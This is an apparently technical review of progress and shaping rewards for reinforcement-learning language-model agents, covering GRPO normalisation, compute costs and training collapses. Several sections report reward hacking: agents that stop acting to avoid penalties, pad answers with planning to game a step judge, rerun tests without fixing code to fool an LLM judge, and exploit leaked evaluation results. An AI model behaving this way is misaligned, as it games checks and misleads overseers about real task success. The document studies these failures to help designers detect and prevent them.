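Liu and colleagues trained the outcome-only model for as many updates as both stages of their full method, but the table shows the model with sub-questions after only the first stage. That model therefore reached 65.9% with fewer updates, though problems that trigger the sub-questions need a second set of eight rollouts. The method also requires intermediate answers that a program can check, which are easier to write for a mathematics problem than for an open-ended task such as designing a user interface.

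### Supplying a demonstration

Easier tasks may not help if none of them leads the agent to try the missing action. A demonstration can supply that action, as in the access-control task, but someone has to know the solution already. Li and Shi could generate demonstrations because they wrote the environment's rules. The designer of a real system may know that agents fail but not know which step the agents are missing.

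When finished solutions aren't available for every task, a stronger model may be able to guide the agent's own attempts. Verma recommends this for software repair, through *on-policy distillation*. The agent generates its own rollouts, and training moves its probability for each token towards the stronger model's. This gives a signal at every token, even if the rollout fails.

Verma tested the method only on grade-school mathematics, where training raised accuracy from 89.5% to 90.5%, which is within the noise. The model was already good at those problems, so the test shows that the training software works but gives little evidence about whether distillation can make an unreachable task reachable. The method also needs a teacher that can do the task and that divides text into the same tokens as the model being trained.

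### Penalising bad moves

Li and Shi themselves prefer to penalise actions that a program can recognise as mistakes, again because of variance. An agent that never completes a task may still make a particular mistake in some rollouts and avoid it in others. If 30% of rollouts contain a destructive command, 94% of groups of eight will include both rollouts with one and rollouts without.

They tested this on repair tasks from SWE-smith, using an 8-billion-parameter model that solved almost none of them. The rules penalised repeating a failed command or editing code without testing it, and rewarded running tests and making edits. With the outcome reward alone, the agent took about 1.5 productive actions per attempt throughout training. With the rules added, this rose to 6.5 in one run and 11.4 in another. Repeated errors and untested edits also became less common.

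Productive actions rose partly because the rules rewarded some of them directly, so the fall in mistakes is better evidence that the agent learned from failed attempts. It learned to work more carefully, but it solved no more bugs because the problems were still too hard for it.

Training with only a penalty can be worse than no training at all. Li and Shi trained a 30-billion-parameter model to prove theorems in Lean, using only a penalty for each step that produced an error. In all three runs, its success rate fell to nearly zero because the easiest way to avoid errors is to attempt nothing, a problem they call the *inaction trap*. When they added credit for progress, two of three runs still collapsed, while the third reached complete success.

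Li and Shi's main safeguard is to keep the outcome reward, so that the agent has a reason to act. Their variance formula implies that this can't protect an agent that never succeeds. Suppose eight attempts at the database repair all fail. In four, the agent submits immediately. In the other four, it starts work but issues one destructive command, for a penalty of 0.1. GRPO gives an advantage of +1 to each immediate submission and −1 to each attempt where the agent started work. The outcome reward is 0 for all eight, so including it changes nothing. Credit for completed stages could reverse the ranking, but only if the agent completed some in the attempts where it started work.

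The choice of rules also matters. When training an agent on airline customer service, Li and Shi tried generic rules, such as asking for confirmation before making a risky call to the booking system. Within a few iterations the agent stopped making those calls, which satisfied the rules but left the customers' requests undone. Rules that required steps the task needs, such as looking up a reservation before changing it, didn't have this effect.

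Penalties also need a reliable detector. On a set of customer-service tasks, Li and Shi compared a fixed rule with a model that judged its own actions. The model caught every violation, but about 6% of the actions it flagged were not violations. Training with the rule reduced violations to 0.38 per attempt. Training with the model's judgments resulted in 0.94 per attempt and no successes. Li and Shi attribute the worse results to the false alarms, because a frozen copy of the judge did no better. The comparison is weak evidence, though. With the rule, the success rate averaged 0.33 over three runs with a standard deviation of 0.47, which is what one run that always succeeded and two that always failed would give.

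Penalties worked best on system-administration and customer-service tasks that the agent could already learn from the outcome reward. With that reward alone, agents solved the tasks but broke a rule in nearly every attempt. Li and Shi's full method added penalties, a few demonstrations, and credit for following the rules, then gradually removed the added rewards. Violations fell to nearly zero while success stayed high. Without the credit and the demonstrations, results varied widely between runs.

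## What progress rewards have gained in training, and at what cost

A progress reward can produce updates from groups in which every rollout fails. To decide whether to use one, a designer also needs to know how the trained model compares with one trained on the outcome reward alone, and how much compute each required.

### A comparison on long agent tasks

Hu and colleagues made this comparison by training a 9-billion-parameter model on 264 of their smaller tasks with several different rewards. They then tested it on 18 tasks from Agents' Last Exam, a benchmark of long professional tasks written by experts. The 18 tasks cover mathematics, science, machine learning, coding and system administration. The model attempted each task five times, and the benchmark's graders scored every attempt from 0 to 1.

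| Training | Mean score | Mean of the best of five | Tasks solved at least once | GPU-hours per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.33 | 1 | – |
| Outcome only | 0.25 | 0.32 | 1 | 16.7 |
| Changes in progress, compared by turn | 0.29 | 0.40 | 2 | 9.0 |
| Changes in progress, compared by rollout | 0.28 | 0.35 | 1 | 10.9 |
| Progress itself at every turn | 0.29 | 0.35 | 1 | 9.7 |

Training on the outcome reward alone did not change the mean score, while the method Hu and colleagues recommend (third row) raised it to 0.29. Outcome-only training also used nearly twice as much GPU time per step. Each step needs eight groups in which the rewards differ, and the software discards any other group and samples a replacement, which happens far more often with the outcome reward.

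However, the test is so small that one task going from always failed to always solved would raise the mean by 0.056, more than the whole gain. The number of tasks solved within five attempts rose from one to two, which Hu and colleagues describe as an 83% improvement. They also used a single random seed for every run, so the table doesn't show how much the scores would vary with repeated training.

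The last two rows show other ways of using the same progress scores. One variant compares each turn's return with the group's average over whole rollouts, which gives late turns too little credit. The other rewards every turn with Φ itself and gives it no credit for what follows, so a turn that changes nothing in a nearly finished database receives more reward than one that completes the first stage of an untouched database. The model still reached a mean score of 0.29, but its rollouts were longer, and more of them reached the text limit before submitting.

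All three progress rewards did better than the outcome reward, and their mean scores differ by only 0.01, so the experiment is better evidence for rewarding progress than for any particular formula. The recommended method leads by 0.05 on the best of five attempts, but one extra solved task could account for that difference.

### Larger models

Hu and colleagues then trained a 27-billion-parameter model on their full collection, which took about four days on eight servers with A100 GPUs. On the same 18 tasks, the model's mean score rose from 0.33 to 0.40, and the number of tasks it solved at least once rose from three to five. The net gain in solved tasks came entirely from mathematics and science. On 18 tasks from Terminal-Bench 4.0, each about eight hours of work for an expert, the share of successful attempts rose from 4% to 10%.

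These figures compare the trained model with the untrained one, so they include everything it learned from the new tasks, not just the effect of the progress reward. Hu and colleagues say the advantage over outcome-only training is larger at this size, but they report ablation scores only for the 9-billion-parameter model.

They also applied the method to GLM-5.3-Flash, a much larger open model, and called the resulting model TEV-320B. The table shows how it performed on two versions of Terminal-Bench.

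| | Successful attempts, before and after | Tasks solved at least once in five attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 3.0 (22 tasks) | 20% → 27% | 11 → 12 |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 (18 tasks) | 29% → 37% | 10 → 10 |

The model succeeded more often, but on almost the same number of tasks. Hu and colleagues conclude that training mainly made it more reliable on tasks it could already solve. Five attempts per task can easily miss small gains on the other tasks. If training raised the success rate on a task from 0% to 5%, the model would still fail all five attempts 77% of the time. Large gains on those tasks would have shown up, but there is little sign of them.

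A strong model may also benefit less from a progress reward. It succeeds more often, so more of its groups contain both successes and failures, and in those groups the outcome reward has four times the weight of the progress reward.

### Speed and stability in theorem proving

Li and Shi trained models on algebra problems from MiniF2F, with or without a credit for each proof step that reduced the number of open goals. They counted the iterations until the model solved 90% of a fixed set of held-out problems. They ran each setting of this main comparison five times, which makes it more informative about variation between runs.

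| Model | Reward | Optimiser | Iterations to 90% | Diverged runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion parameters | Outcome and progress | Muon | 4.4 | 0 of 5 |
| 4 billion | Outcome only | Muon | 7.0 | 1 of 5 |
| 30 billion | Outcome and progress | Muon | 5.4 | 0 of 5 |
| 30 billion | Outcome only | Muon | 8.5 | 3 of 5 |
| 30 billion | Outcome only | AdamW | 19.2 | 0 of 5 |

With the same optimiser, the progress credit made training about 1.6 times as fast at both sizes. A run counts as diverged if a safeguard stopped it because the gradients had exploded or the model's outputs had become too uniform. The averages exclude diverged runs, so the 8.5 figure comes from only two runs.

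All the surviving Muon runs ended with complete success, with or without the credit, so the credit brought the models to the same result sooner. These problems were too easy to show whether the credit could also have produced a better final model.

For the larger model, the gain in stability may matter more than the gain in speed. Without the credit, one of Li and Shi's optimisers failed in three of five runs, and the other needed 19.2 iterations. That is 3.6 times as many as with the credit, but the runs being compared also used different optimisers. Li and Shi suggest that the credit steadies training by always supplying a useful gradient. With it, every iteration produced an update, while outcome-only training produced none in about 16 of 40 iterations.

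An earlier pilot had suggested a much larger benefit. In a single run, training was 2.4 times as fast with the progress credit, but when Li and Shi ran the same configuration again, the outcome reward did better. They had no control over the random sampling of rollouts, and training at this scale tended to go either very well or very badly. Comparing one run of each method can therefore favor the wrong one, which is a reason for caution about the 9-billion-parameter results too.

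### Starting with the share of tests passed

A progress reward can also be useful for only the first part of training. *RL Grokking Recipe* (Sun, Cao and colleagues, 2025) uses a family of programming puzzles that a 4-billion-parameter model failed to solve even with 128 attempts at each. The puzzles come from Manufactoria, a game in which robots carry strips of coloured tape through a factory. The model has to write a program that accepts or rejects each robot based on its tape, for instance accepting only robots whose tape contains green, green, red, blue, blue in that order. Sun and colleagues invented the programming language, so the model can't have seen it before.

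They tried three ways of rewarding the model on 742 training puzzles:

- With a reward only for programs that passed every test, the model learned nothing.
- With the share of tests passed as the reward, it improved for about 100 steps and then stalled, with almost no program passing every test.
- With the share of tests first and the all-or-nothing reward afterwards, fewer than 1% of programs passed every test for about 450 further steps. The success rate then rose abruptly to nearly 100%.

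The final model also solved the 100 test puzzles, and Sun and colleagues saw similar jumps with other models and other kinds of problem.

Partial credit was possible here because each test checks the program on a different tape. A program with the wrong rule can still sort some tapes correctly, so failed attempts earn different scores. In the software repairs that Li and Shi examined, failed attempts all earned the same score.

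The same property probably explains why rewarding the share of tests passed stopped helping. A roughly correct rule can pass most of the tests, and an attempt at the exact rule may pass fewer until every detail is right. The all-or-nothing reward gives no credit for a rough rule, but it needs an occasional success. Each training step used 48 groups of 16 programs. If one program in 1,000 passes every test, about three groups in every four steps contain a success. The initial phase only has to raise the success rate to about that level.

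Switching rewards also avoids a problem with keeping the final progress score, which can reward a model for preserving partial work at the expense of success. After the switch, the model trains only on whether it solves the puzzle. But the designer has to decide when to switch, and the success rate then stays flat for so long that it is hard to tell whether the decision was right. Someone watching only that rate might well have stopped the run after 300 steps.

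The method failed on a harder family of puzzles. The share of tests passed rose a little and levelled off, and no program passed all of them. Sun and colleagues also tried replacing the initial phase with training on easier puzzles. Puzzles about matching patterns of colours prepared the model well for the target family, but equally difficult puzzles that treated colours as binary numbers did not. This agrees with Prakash and Buvanesh's finding that an easier task helps if it requires the same method as the hard one.

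### Credit for successful tool calls

The largest increase in the share of groups that produce an update comes from a voice agent. In *SpeechGym*, Fan, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a 30-billion-parameter model to handle customer-service calls. It listens to a simulated caller, answers in speech, and uses tools to look up or change records. Each successful tool call earned 0.1 and each failed one lost 0.1, in addition to the outcome reward at the end. The share of groups that produced an update rose from 16% with the outcome reward alone to 99.6% with the tool-call rewards added.

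The trained agent completed 53% of the tasks in τ-Voice, a separately built test with different voices and telephone-quality sound, up from 24% before training. Fan and colleagues compare the agent only with the untrained model, so it is unclear how much of this gain came from the credit for tool calls. They note that training on the outcome alone also works, although it wastes most of the rollouts. The test uses the same set of tasks as the training environment, so the result shows that the agent can cope with new callers and worse sound, but not whether it can handle new tasks.

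Verma's rewards for activity in software repair showed that more useful groups are not enough by themselves. Tool-call credit has a better chance of helping a voice agent because it addresses a common cause of failure. The untrained agent misheard a name or number in 32% of spoken rollouts and made the same kind of error in 2% of text rollouts. A lookup with a misheard order number fails, so the agent loses credit immediately.

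On the test, the agent recovered from mishearing in 62% of cases instead of 42%, and it got stuck repeating a failed action in 5% of tasks instead of 14%. Fan and colleagues acknowledge that their credit is not potential-based. Without discounting, ten successful but unnecessary calls would earn as much as completing the task. There is no sign that the agent exploited this, since its average number of turns fell from 26 to 24.

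### The cost of sampling possible futures

Most of these rewards come from a program or a tool's response. Estimating how a step changes the chance of success takes much more computation. *Are Dense Rewards Worth Their Tokens in GRPO?*, a November 2026 study of 1,668 training runs, measures this extra computation on mathematics problems. It compares methods at equal numbers of generated tokens, equal training time, and equal numbers of updates.

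The study's main step reward splits each solution into six segments at five points. From each point, the model writes four continuations, and the share that reach the right answer estimates the chance of success there. Each segment's reward is the change in this estimate. This resembles Setlur and colleagues' progress reward, with the model being trained also serving as the prover.

The continuations from the first cut cover five sixths of a solution, those from the second cover four sixths, and so on. The 20 continuations are about as long as ten complete solutions, so ten of every eleven tokens go into continuations, matching the measured share of 91%. After generating 12.25 million tokens, a 1.5-billion-parameter model had made 584 updates with the outcome reward alone and only 50 with the step reward.

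After equal numbers of updates, the step reward led outcome-only training by 1.5 percentage points, but it fell behind when the study accounted for compute. The table shows by how much, both with four continuations per cut and with versions that used less compute.

| Continuations per cut | Share of tokens spent on them | Difference at equal tokens | Difference at equal training time |
|---|---|---|---|
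| 4 | 91% | −14.3 points | −7.8 points |
| 2 | 83% | −11.2 | −5.1 |
| 1 | 70% | −6.8 | −2.2 |

The gap is smaller at equal training time because a GPU can generate many continuations at once and doesn't have to train on them. With the same number of tokens, the run with four continuations took 0.14 hours and the outcome-only run took 0.43 hours.

The study also tested four versions of the step reward with longer solutions allowed and the same training time as the outcome reward. All four did worse than outcome-only training, the closest two by 1.1 points. To avoid wasting the continuations' tokens, one version trained on them as well as the original solutions. It did worst, 5.2 points behind, because the larger updates took so long.

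Replacing the continuations with a small learned critic removed the extra tokens. At equal tokens, training with either form of the critic scored within a point of outcome-only training. But fitting the critic increased training time by almost a quarter, and at equal time the two forms scored 0.7 and 1.2 points lower than outcome-only training.

### A good direction with too much weight

An earlier experiment in *Are Dense Rewards Worth Their Tokens in GRPO?* compared methods after 32 updates each, without adjusting for differences in compute. With a step-reward weight of 1 or less, results were within 3 points of outcome-only training. With a weight of 5, accuracy fell from 25% to 12% during training and ended 12.4 points below outcome-only training.

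The direction of the updates doesn't explain this failure. The study compared the step reward's contribution with a separate estimate of the direction that would raise accuracy. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, agreement stayed at or above 0.969 throughout the run, even as accuracy fell. Meanwhile, the model's outputs became more random, and by the usual measure of drift, it moved about 30 times as far from its starting policy as it did when the step reward had a low weight.

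According to the study, this is consistent with optimising the step reward too strongly. An estimate of the best direction applies only to a small step from the current policy and doesn't show how large a step is safe. A reward can therefore pass a test of direction on one batch and still ruin the model at the chosen weight.

Comparisons between rewards also depend on how well the baseline is tuned. For one model in the study, doubling the learning rate raised the accuracy of outcome-only training by 1.9 points, more than the step reward's lead at equal updates. For another, the same change lowered accuracy by about 3 points. If a progress reward leads by only a point or two, the reason may be that the baseline's learning rate was badly chosen.

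### Why checking the state is cheaper

Estimating the chance of success requires the model to generate many possible futures, while a progress check needs only the current state. Hu and colleagues report that grading a submission took a median of 0.3 seconds. Rollouts by Gemini 3.6 Flash on the same collection of tasks took a median of 12.4 minutes and 41 tool calls. If scoring progress takes as long as grading, doing it after every call adds about 12 seconds to a rollout, or less than 2% of its time.

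Sampled estimates would take far more compute for such agents than for mathematics problems. The untrained 27-billion-parameter model typically made 19 tool calls and generated 30,000 tokens per rollout. Sampling four continuations after every call except the last would add as much text as 36 more rollouts, or over a million tokens. Each continuation would also need its own copy of the files as they were at that point.

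State checks can be slow too. When Li and Shi trained models to prove theorems, generating each step took milliseconds but checking it in Lean took seconds, so the GPU was idle most of the time. The outcome reward needs the same checks, since only Lean can confirm that a proof is complete, so counting the remaining goals as well adds almost no time.

GPU time also excludes the work of building the generators and scorers that allow progress to be checked with little compute. A designer who uses a judge model instead avoids much of this work but adds model calls throughout training. These judgements don't require continuations, so they probably take more compute than a state check but less than a sampled estimate.

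### What the cost comparison leaves open for agents

*Are Dense Rewards Worth Their Tokens in GRPO?* compares rewards at equal token use, on mathematics problems with numerical answers and with models of up to 4 billion parameters. The models wrote each solution in one go, without tools. They succeeded often enough to learn from the outcome reward, and the 1.5-billion-parameter model reached about 41% accuracy with that reward alone. Tokens saved on continuations therefore allowed additional useful updates.

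On tasks where nearly every group fails, outcome-only training gains little from spending the saved tokens on more rollouts, because most of the extra groups produce no update. A progress score that takes little compute could therefore do better at equal compute as well as at an equal number of updates. Hu and colleagues' ablation suggests this, since their progress reward reached a higher score and used 46% less GPU time per step.

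Those times are averages per step, though. A fair comparison would fix the total budget, including discarded groups and tool run time, and would need more runs. The matched-compute study used up to 60 seeds to measure differences of one or two points, while the agent ablation used one seed and 18 test tasks.

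## How progress rewards train the wrong behaviour

A progress score can make an agent worse even if it takes little compute and differs within every group. One cause is a reward loop, in which the agent collects the same reward repeatedly. Even without a loop, the training algorithm can exaggerate tiny differences in the score, or the behaviour that raises the score can stop leading to success.

### How normalisation cancels the shaping weight

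Suppose four rollouts of the repair task fail with final progress of 0.10, 0.12, 0.11 and 0.13. With a shaping weight of λ, their rewards are λ times these numbers. The mean is 0.115λ and the standard deviation is about 0.0112λ, so GRPO computes

A = λ(Φ − 0.115) / 0.0112λ = (Φ − 0.115) / 0.0112

The weight λ cancels, so the advantages are about −1.3, 0.4, −0.4 and 1.3 whether λ is 1 or 0.01. Software usually adds a constant such as 0.000001 to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero, but the constant matters here only if λ is around 0.0001 or less.

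A small weight does limit the effect of the progress reward when a rollout in the group succeeds. If the fourth rollout had passed, with λ = 0.25, the advantages of the failures with progress scores of 0.10 and 0.12 would differ by 0.009. When all four fail, they differ by 1.8, about 190 times as much. A small weight therefore protects against this problem only in groups where the outcome reward already provides a signal.

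### The Dark Room study

In *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel*, Wang (2026) tested what this amplification does over a whole training run. The title refers to an old puzzle about why an agent that minimises surprise wouldn't stay in a dark room where nothing happens.

Most of the experiments use ALFWorld's household tasks. At each step, the agent predicts parts of its next observation, such as its location and whether it will see any objects, and a program checks the prediction. The agent receives a reward of λ(Φₜ − Φₜ₋₁), where Φₜ is the prediction's accuracy at step t and λ = 0.1. These rewards add up to at most 0.1 over a rollout, while completing the task earns 10.

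Φ here scores the policy's own predictions, whereas a potential scores the state of the task, so the formula only looks like potential-based shaping. The same kitchen can score 0 or 1 depending on what the policy wrote. If the predictions counted as part of the state, Φ would be a proper potential, but the reward would still lack the deduction at the end that policy invariance requires.

The small total also gives less protection than it seems to, because the software treated each step as a separate sample and divided by the standard deviation across all the steps of four rollouts, up to 200 values. Changes in accuracy from step to step therefore affected the advantages, even though they nearly cancelled over a rollout. In groups where every rollout failed, advantages reached magnitudes of 5 to 9. With only four values, one per rollout, none could exceed 1.5.

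The study covers 74 training configurations, and Wang registered predictions before the runs finished. Across ALFWorld and WebShop, a simulated online shop, all eleven runs that kept this reward with ordinary normalisation collapsed. In ALFWorld, the agents ended with perfect predictions and no completed tasks. This happened with models of 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters and with weights of 0.01, 0.03 and 0.1. One registered prediction, that the largest model would collapse last, was wrong because the 4-billion-parameter model lasted longer.

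The collapse reinforces itself. While every attempt fails in most groups, differences in prediction accuracy dominate the updates, so the agent learns to stay where it can predict what comes next. It then completes fewer tasks, which produces more all-fail groups. When Wang replayed one collapsed agent, it visited 1.25 locations per attempt, compared with 4.6 for a healthy one, and 93% of its actions repeated the previous action. It also looked better than the healthy agent on one measure, because it issued far fewer invalid commands.

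The table shows how often the 4-billion-parameter model completed 140 ALFWorld tasks after different kinds of training.

| Prediction reward | Division by standard deviation | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| No | Yes | 44.1% (mean of three runs) |
| Yes | Yes | 0.7% |
| Yes | No | 52.9% |
| No | No | 57.9% |
| Yes | Yes, but all-fail groups discarded | 40.7% |

Removing the division was enough to prevent the collapse, but the agent did at least as well with no prediction reward at all. Discarding all-fail groups also prevented the collapse, but a designer who adds a progress reward to learn from those groups can't discard them.

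The collapse seems to come from dividing by the standard deviation of a small group, not from normalisation in general. A variant of GRPO that also groups individual steps, but still divides by a group's standard deviation, collapsed too. PPO did not collapse, and neither did a method that divides by the standard deviation of the whole batch.

Wang also tried normalising the prediction reward separately and limiting its contribution to λ. The agent didn't collapse, but it completed only 27.9% and 32.1% of tasks in two runs, compared with 42.9% and 40.7% for matched runs without the reward. Li and Shi had good results with separate normalisation, but their rules gave credit for steps the task required.

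The collapse was hard to reverse. Wang resumed one collapsed run without the division, and the success rate was zero in all 11 tests over the next 50 steps. Every prediction was correct and every task failed, so the rewards barely differed and left almost nothing to learn from.

An alternative is to teach the predictions through an ordinary training loss instead of the reward. This raised the 4-billion-parameter model's average to 59.5%, but training it on shuffled predictions or random words worked at least as well, so the gain didn't come from learning about the environment. With the 8-billion-parameter model, two of the three runs trained on correct predictions fell to zero.

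### Which scores are dangerous

According to Wang, a score is dangerous if it keeps varying within groups while that variation dominates the advantages. One test rewarded the agent for the confidence it reported in its own predictions. The agent immediately reported high confidence everywhere, so the variation disappeared, and training didn't collapse.

For a progress reward to train the wrong behaviour, the policy must also be able to control the score. Wang replaced the prediction score with random numbers that varied as much. No behaviour could raise this reward, so success during training never fell to zero and stayed there, although it ended at 23.4% instead of 49.5%.

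These two conditions don't fully predict a collapse. Wang expected that rewarding only increases in accuracy would be safe, because increases stop once predictions are perfect. But accuracy levelled off at about 0.92 and kept fluctuating, and every recovery earned a reward. The agent completed 32.1% of tasks, fewer than without the reward, but it didn't collapse. Wang suggests that a collapse may also require a useless behaviour that earns the maximum score, such as repeating one fully predictable action.

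*The Filter Metric is Safety-Critical* supports this with a simpler reward: 1 for a correct answer to a grade-school mathematics problem, minus a length penalty of up to 0.3. When every answer in a group is wrong, the shortest one scores best. With ordinary GRPO, a 1.5-billion-parameter model fell from about 72% accuracy to an average of 8% over four runs, and its answers shrank to a few tokens. In a single run without the division by the standard deviation, the model ended at 72%.

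When the study reversed the penalty so that the longest wrong answer scored best, the model still ended at 74%. It also performed well when wrong answers in the expected format scored higher than other wrong answers. Each result came from a single run of 40 steps, but the pattern makes sense because a model can lengthen or format an answer without losing the solution, while a three-token answer has no room for the working.

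### When amplification helps

The same arithmetic helps when failed rollouts with higher scores really are closer to success. On Hu and colleagues' retail task, failed rollouts with progress of 0.05 and 0.26 earn rewards that differ by only about 0.05 at λ = 0.25, but normalisation can turn this difference into a full-sized update.

The agent has to do the work to earn the maximum, because Φ reaches 1 only when the files pass the final check. In the Dark Room experiments, by contrast, the agent could make perfect predictions without doing any of the household task.

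A coarse score also reduces the risk. If Φ counts individual records, a rollout may score 0.11 instead of 0.10 by luck, and normalisation can give that small difference a large effect. With six levels, rollouts that reach the same stage get the same score.

Without the division, the weight λ again controls how much progress affects the advantages. In the example with four failures and λ = 0.25, the largest advantage would be about 0.004, compared with 0.75 for a lone success under the outcome reward. Differences that small would hardly affect training, but a difference between progress of 0.05 and 0.69 would still change the reward by 0.16. The designer may then need a larger weight for the model to learn much from groups where every attempt fails.

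### Good habits that stop helping

A score that tracks success early in training can lower the agent's performance later. Li and Shi give the example of rewarding careful procedure, such as reading a file before overwriting it. At first, careful attempts get further, so rewarding care also raises the success rate. Once the agent can do the task, it can still earn more reward by adding unnecessary checks. On their chain of file operations, keeping the rewards at full strength led to longer attempts with more procedure than the task required, and lowered final success.

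Groups in which every rollout succeeds explain part of this. At a success rate of 90%, about 43% of groups of eight contain no failure. If some rollouts in such a group include more checks than others, the update depends only on the checks, and dividing by the standard deviation again cancels the weight.

Such groups can become common. *PAPO* (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model on outcomes alone and found that the share of samples with zero advantage rose from about 40% to 69%. That share includes samples from groups in which every rollout failed.

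Fading out the added reward removes this pressure late in training. *Reward prediction for representation learning and reward shaping* (2021) multiplies the shaping reward by (H − I)/H after I of H planned episodes, so that errors in a learned predictor matter less as training goes on. Li and Shi fade the reward only once the agent follows the rules reliably.

With group normalisation, gradually reducing the progress reward's weight, λ, may have little effect until λ is almost zero. In one of Wang's runs, λ had fallen only from 0.1 to about 0.07 when performance began to decline, and the agent didn't recover after λ reached zero. A faster fade, completed before the decline would have started, left the agent at about 40% success during training.

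If a progress function equals 1 for every completed task, all successful rollouts get the same progress score, so this problem is not a reason to fade the progress reward. Li and Shi's reward for reducing the number of open proof goals is similarly linked to finishing the proof. When they faded it, the 4-billion-parameter model needed 5.3 iterations instead of 4.4 to reach their threshold, and final success was about the same.

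### When progress has to fall first

An agent sometimes has to undo earlier work to finish a task. In the example of the badly built table of product names, deleting the table lowered Φ from 0.55 to 0.25, and rebuilding it perfectly raised Φ to 0.725. If no attempt completes the whole task, only final progress matters. If the agent rebuilds successfully with probability q, deleting the table gives an average final Φ of 0.25 + 0.475q, which is better than leaving it alone only when q is above 63%. An agent that succeeds half the time will therefore learn to leave the bad table in place, and will stop getting practice at rebuilding.

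Trott, Zheng and colleagues (2019) demonstrate this in *Keeping Your Distance*. They used PPO to train an agent in a maze, rewarding it according to how close it was to the goal at the end of each attempt. In all five runs, the agent learned to go to a corridor at the top of the maze and never reached the goal. The goal had the highest reward of any place in the maze, but the agent first had to move away from it to get there.

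Their remedy compares two attempts with the same start and goal. An attempt that reaches the goal gets 1. Otherwise its reward is

min(0, −distance to the goal + distance to the other attempt's end)

Suppose a dead end is 2 metres from the goal. If both attempts finish there, each gets a reward of −2. If one instead finishes 5 metres from the goal and 4 metres from the dead end, it gets −1, so leaving the dead end raises its reward. The attempt that stayed would get 0, which would reinforce stopping at the dead end, so the method usually leaves the attempt that finished closer to the goal out of the update unless it reached the goal.

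With this reward, the agent solved the maze in all five runs, while methods that learned from the outcome reward alone rarely found the goal. As the agent becomes reliable, both attempts score 1, so the extra reward disappears without a schedule to phase it out.

Group-relative training already produces attempts from the same start, but the distance between two results is harder to measure for a database. Two databases can differ in thousands of records without either being closer to a solution. *Reward prediction for representation learning and reward shaping* points out that hand-picking the states to avoid is also risky, because each one can create a new dead end.

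When someone knows a good route, the score can measure progress along it. *Mapping Instructions and Visual Observations to Actions with Reinforcement Learning* (2017) adds a trajectory-based shaping term because distance alone misleads an agent that must go around an obstacle. A score like this doesn't penalise the detour, but it may undervalue other good routes.

### Step judges that the policy learns to fool

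When a learned judge scores each step, the way training combines the scores affects how easily a policy can exploit them. In *Stop Summation*, Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025) trained a judge on human labels of steps in mathematical solutions and used it to train models of 1.5 and 7 billion parameters. The usual method credits each step with the sum of its own score and all later ones. *Stop Summation* proposes crediting it with the lowest of these scores instead, and giving no credit to steps after the worst one.

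The table applies both methods to an invented solution that starts well and then makes a mistake.

| Step | Judge's score | Credit by sum | Credit by minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restate the problem | 0.9 | 1.8 | −0.6 |
| Choose a method | 0.9 | 0.9 | −0.6 |
| Plan the calculation | 0.9 | 0 | −0.6 |
| Calculate wrongly | −0.6 | −0.9 | −0.6 |
| Build on the result | −0.3 | −0.3 | 0 |

Summing makes the opening steps more likely and the calculation less likely. The model can raise its total from 1.8 to 2.7 by stopping after the plan, and adding more planning raises it further. Cheng and colleagues found that their model learned to write preliminary thoughts and never solve the problem. Their logs, *Logs of PURE*, show an abrupt change at training step 30. By step 80, average accuracy had fallen to about 30%, from 39.5% before training.

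Using the minimum step reward prevents a long answer from accumulating credit, and a mistake also counts against the steps that led to it. But stopping after the plan would still score 0.9, so the incentive to avoid difficult steps remains. Cheng and colleagues also report answers with only one step or none, and changed the baseline to prevent the one-step answers.

Training with the minimum reached an average of 49.3% on five mathematics benchmarks, compared with 48.3% for outcome rewards, and took about 30% as many steps to reach comparable performance. Adding outcome rewards for a tenth of the problems raised the average to 53.3%, the best result. However, the outcome check accepted some long, repetitive answers as correct, and these could ruin training within five updates.

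If the reward were the change in the judge's score instead, the policy would have no incentive to pad an answer with extra steps, though it could still gain reward by misleading the judge about the final state.

Agents can fool a judge through their actions as well as their words. *Lean4AgenticRL* (2026) describes a reward that a language model gives when it judges that an agent has repeatedly fixed and retested a program. The agent can earn it by running the same test command several times without fixing anything. To prevent this, fixed checks subtract reward for repeated or useless commands. They never add reward, so they don't give the agent a new way to earn credit. *Lean4AgenticRL* finds that these checks largely prevent the most common tricks. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes a related pattern in which agents make the required tool calls but don't use the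 results.

Better wording can also raise a score when the work hasn't improved. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) studied agents that improve themselves using a judge's scores. One change to an agent's wording raised its score, although the agent was no more precise at finding defects.

A judge that predicts failure well can still be a bad reward. On airline customer-service tasks, Li and Shi asked a model to predict which of its own attempts had failed. Its predictions scored 0.63 on a measure that combines missed failures and false alarms, compared with 0.23 for rules based on the airline's policies. When they trained the agent on these judgements, its average task reward fell from 0.01 to 0, whereas with the outcome reward alone it rose from 0.09 to 0.50.

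### Checks before and during training

*The Filter Metric is Safety-Critical* recommends running each model on each task before training and counting the groups in which every rollout fails. A 7-billion-parameter model produced at most one such group in 32 on grade-school mathematics, so the length penalty was unlikely to do harm there, but the same model collapsed on harder problems.

The next check is whether, among failed rollouts of the same task, those with higher scores are closer to a solution. If they aren't, normalisation will turn the error into full-sized updates. The comparison should cover failures alone, because a score can rank successes above failures and still rank the failures wrongly. Someone can read a sample of the failures, or let the agent continue from the end states of two of them and see which leads to success more often.

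Designers should also look for the easiest way to get a high score without doing the task, as Hu and colleagues do with their cheating strategies. Before training, Li and Shi wrote down the easiest exploit for each of their theorem-proving rewards. Tracking the score through several different solutions, including one that deletes and rebuilds a table, can show where necessary work loses credit. Testing a single reference solution would miss this.

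A task with no valid solution can reveal that agents have access to leaked results. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, some agents found saved results from earlier evaluations in their working folders. They scored 100% on six sets of tests, while agents without this access scored between 35% and 89%. The leak became clear because those with access passed a test case that had no valid solution.

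The most important measurement during training is the outcome on held-out tasks, recorded separately from the total reward. If progress keeps rising while success stalls or falls, the highest-scoring failed rollouts usually show what the agent has learned to do. The designer can also record how much of each group's variation in reward comes from the progress score. Wang logged only averages, which can't show when the prediction reward began to dominate.

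Some warning signs appear before success falls. In the runs with a length penalty, answers became shorter before accuracy dropped. For the Dark Room reward, Wang combined three signs into one rule: less varied outputs, prediction accuracy of at least 95%, and attempts that used nearly all the allowed steps. In a separate set of runs, the rule detected all three collapses 73, 53 and 13 steps in advance, with at most one false alarm among 11 healthy runs. Relying only on less varied outputs would have caused more false alarms, because outputs also become less varied when an agent is learning well.

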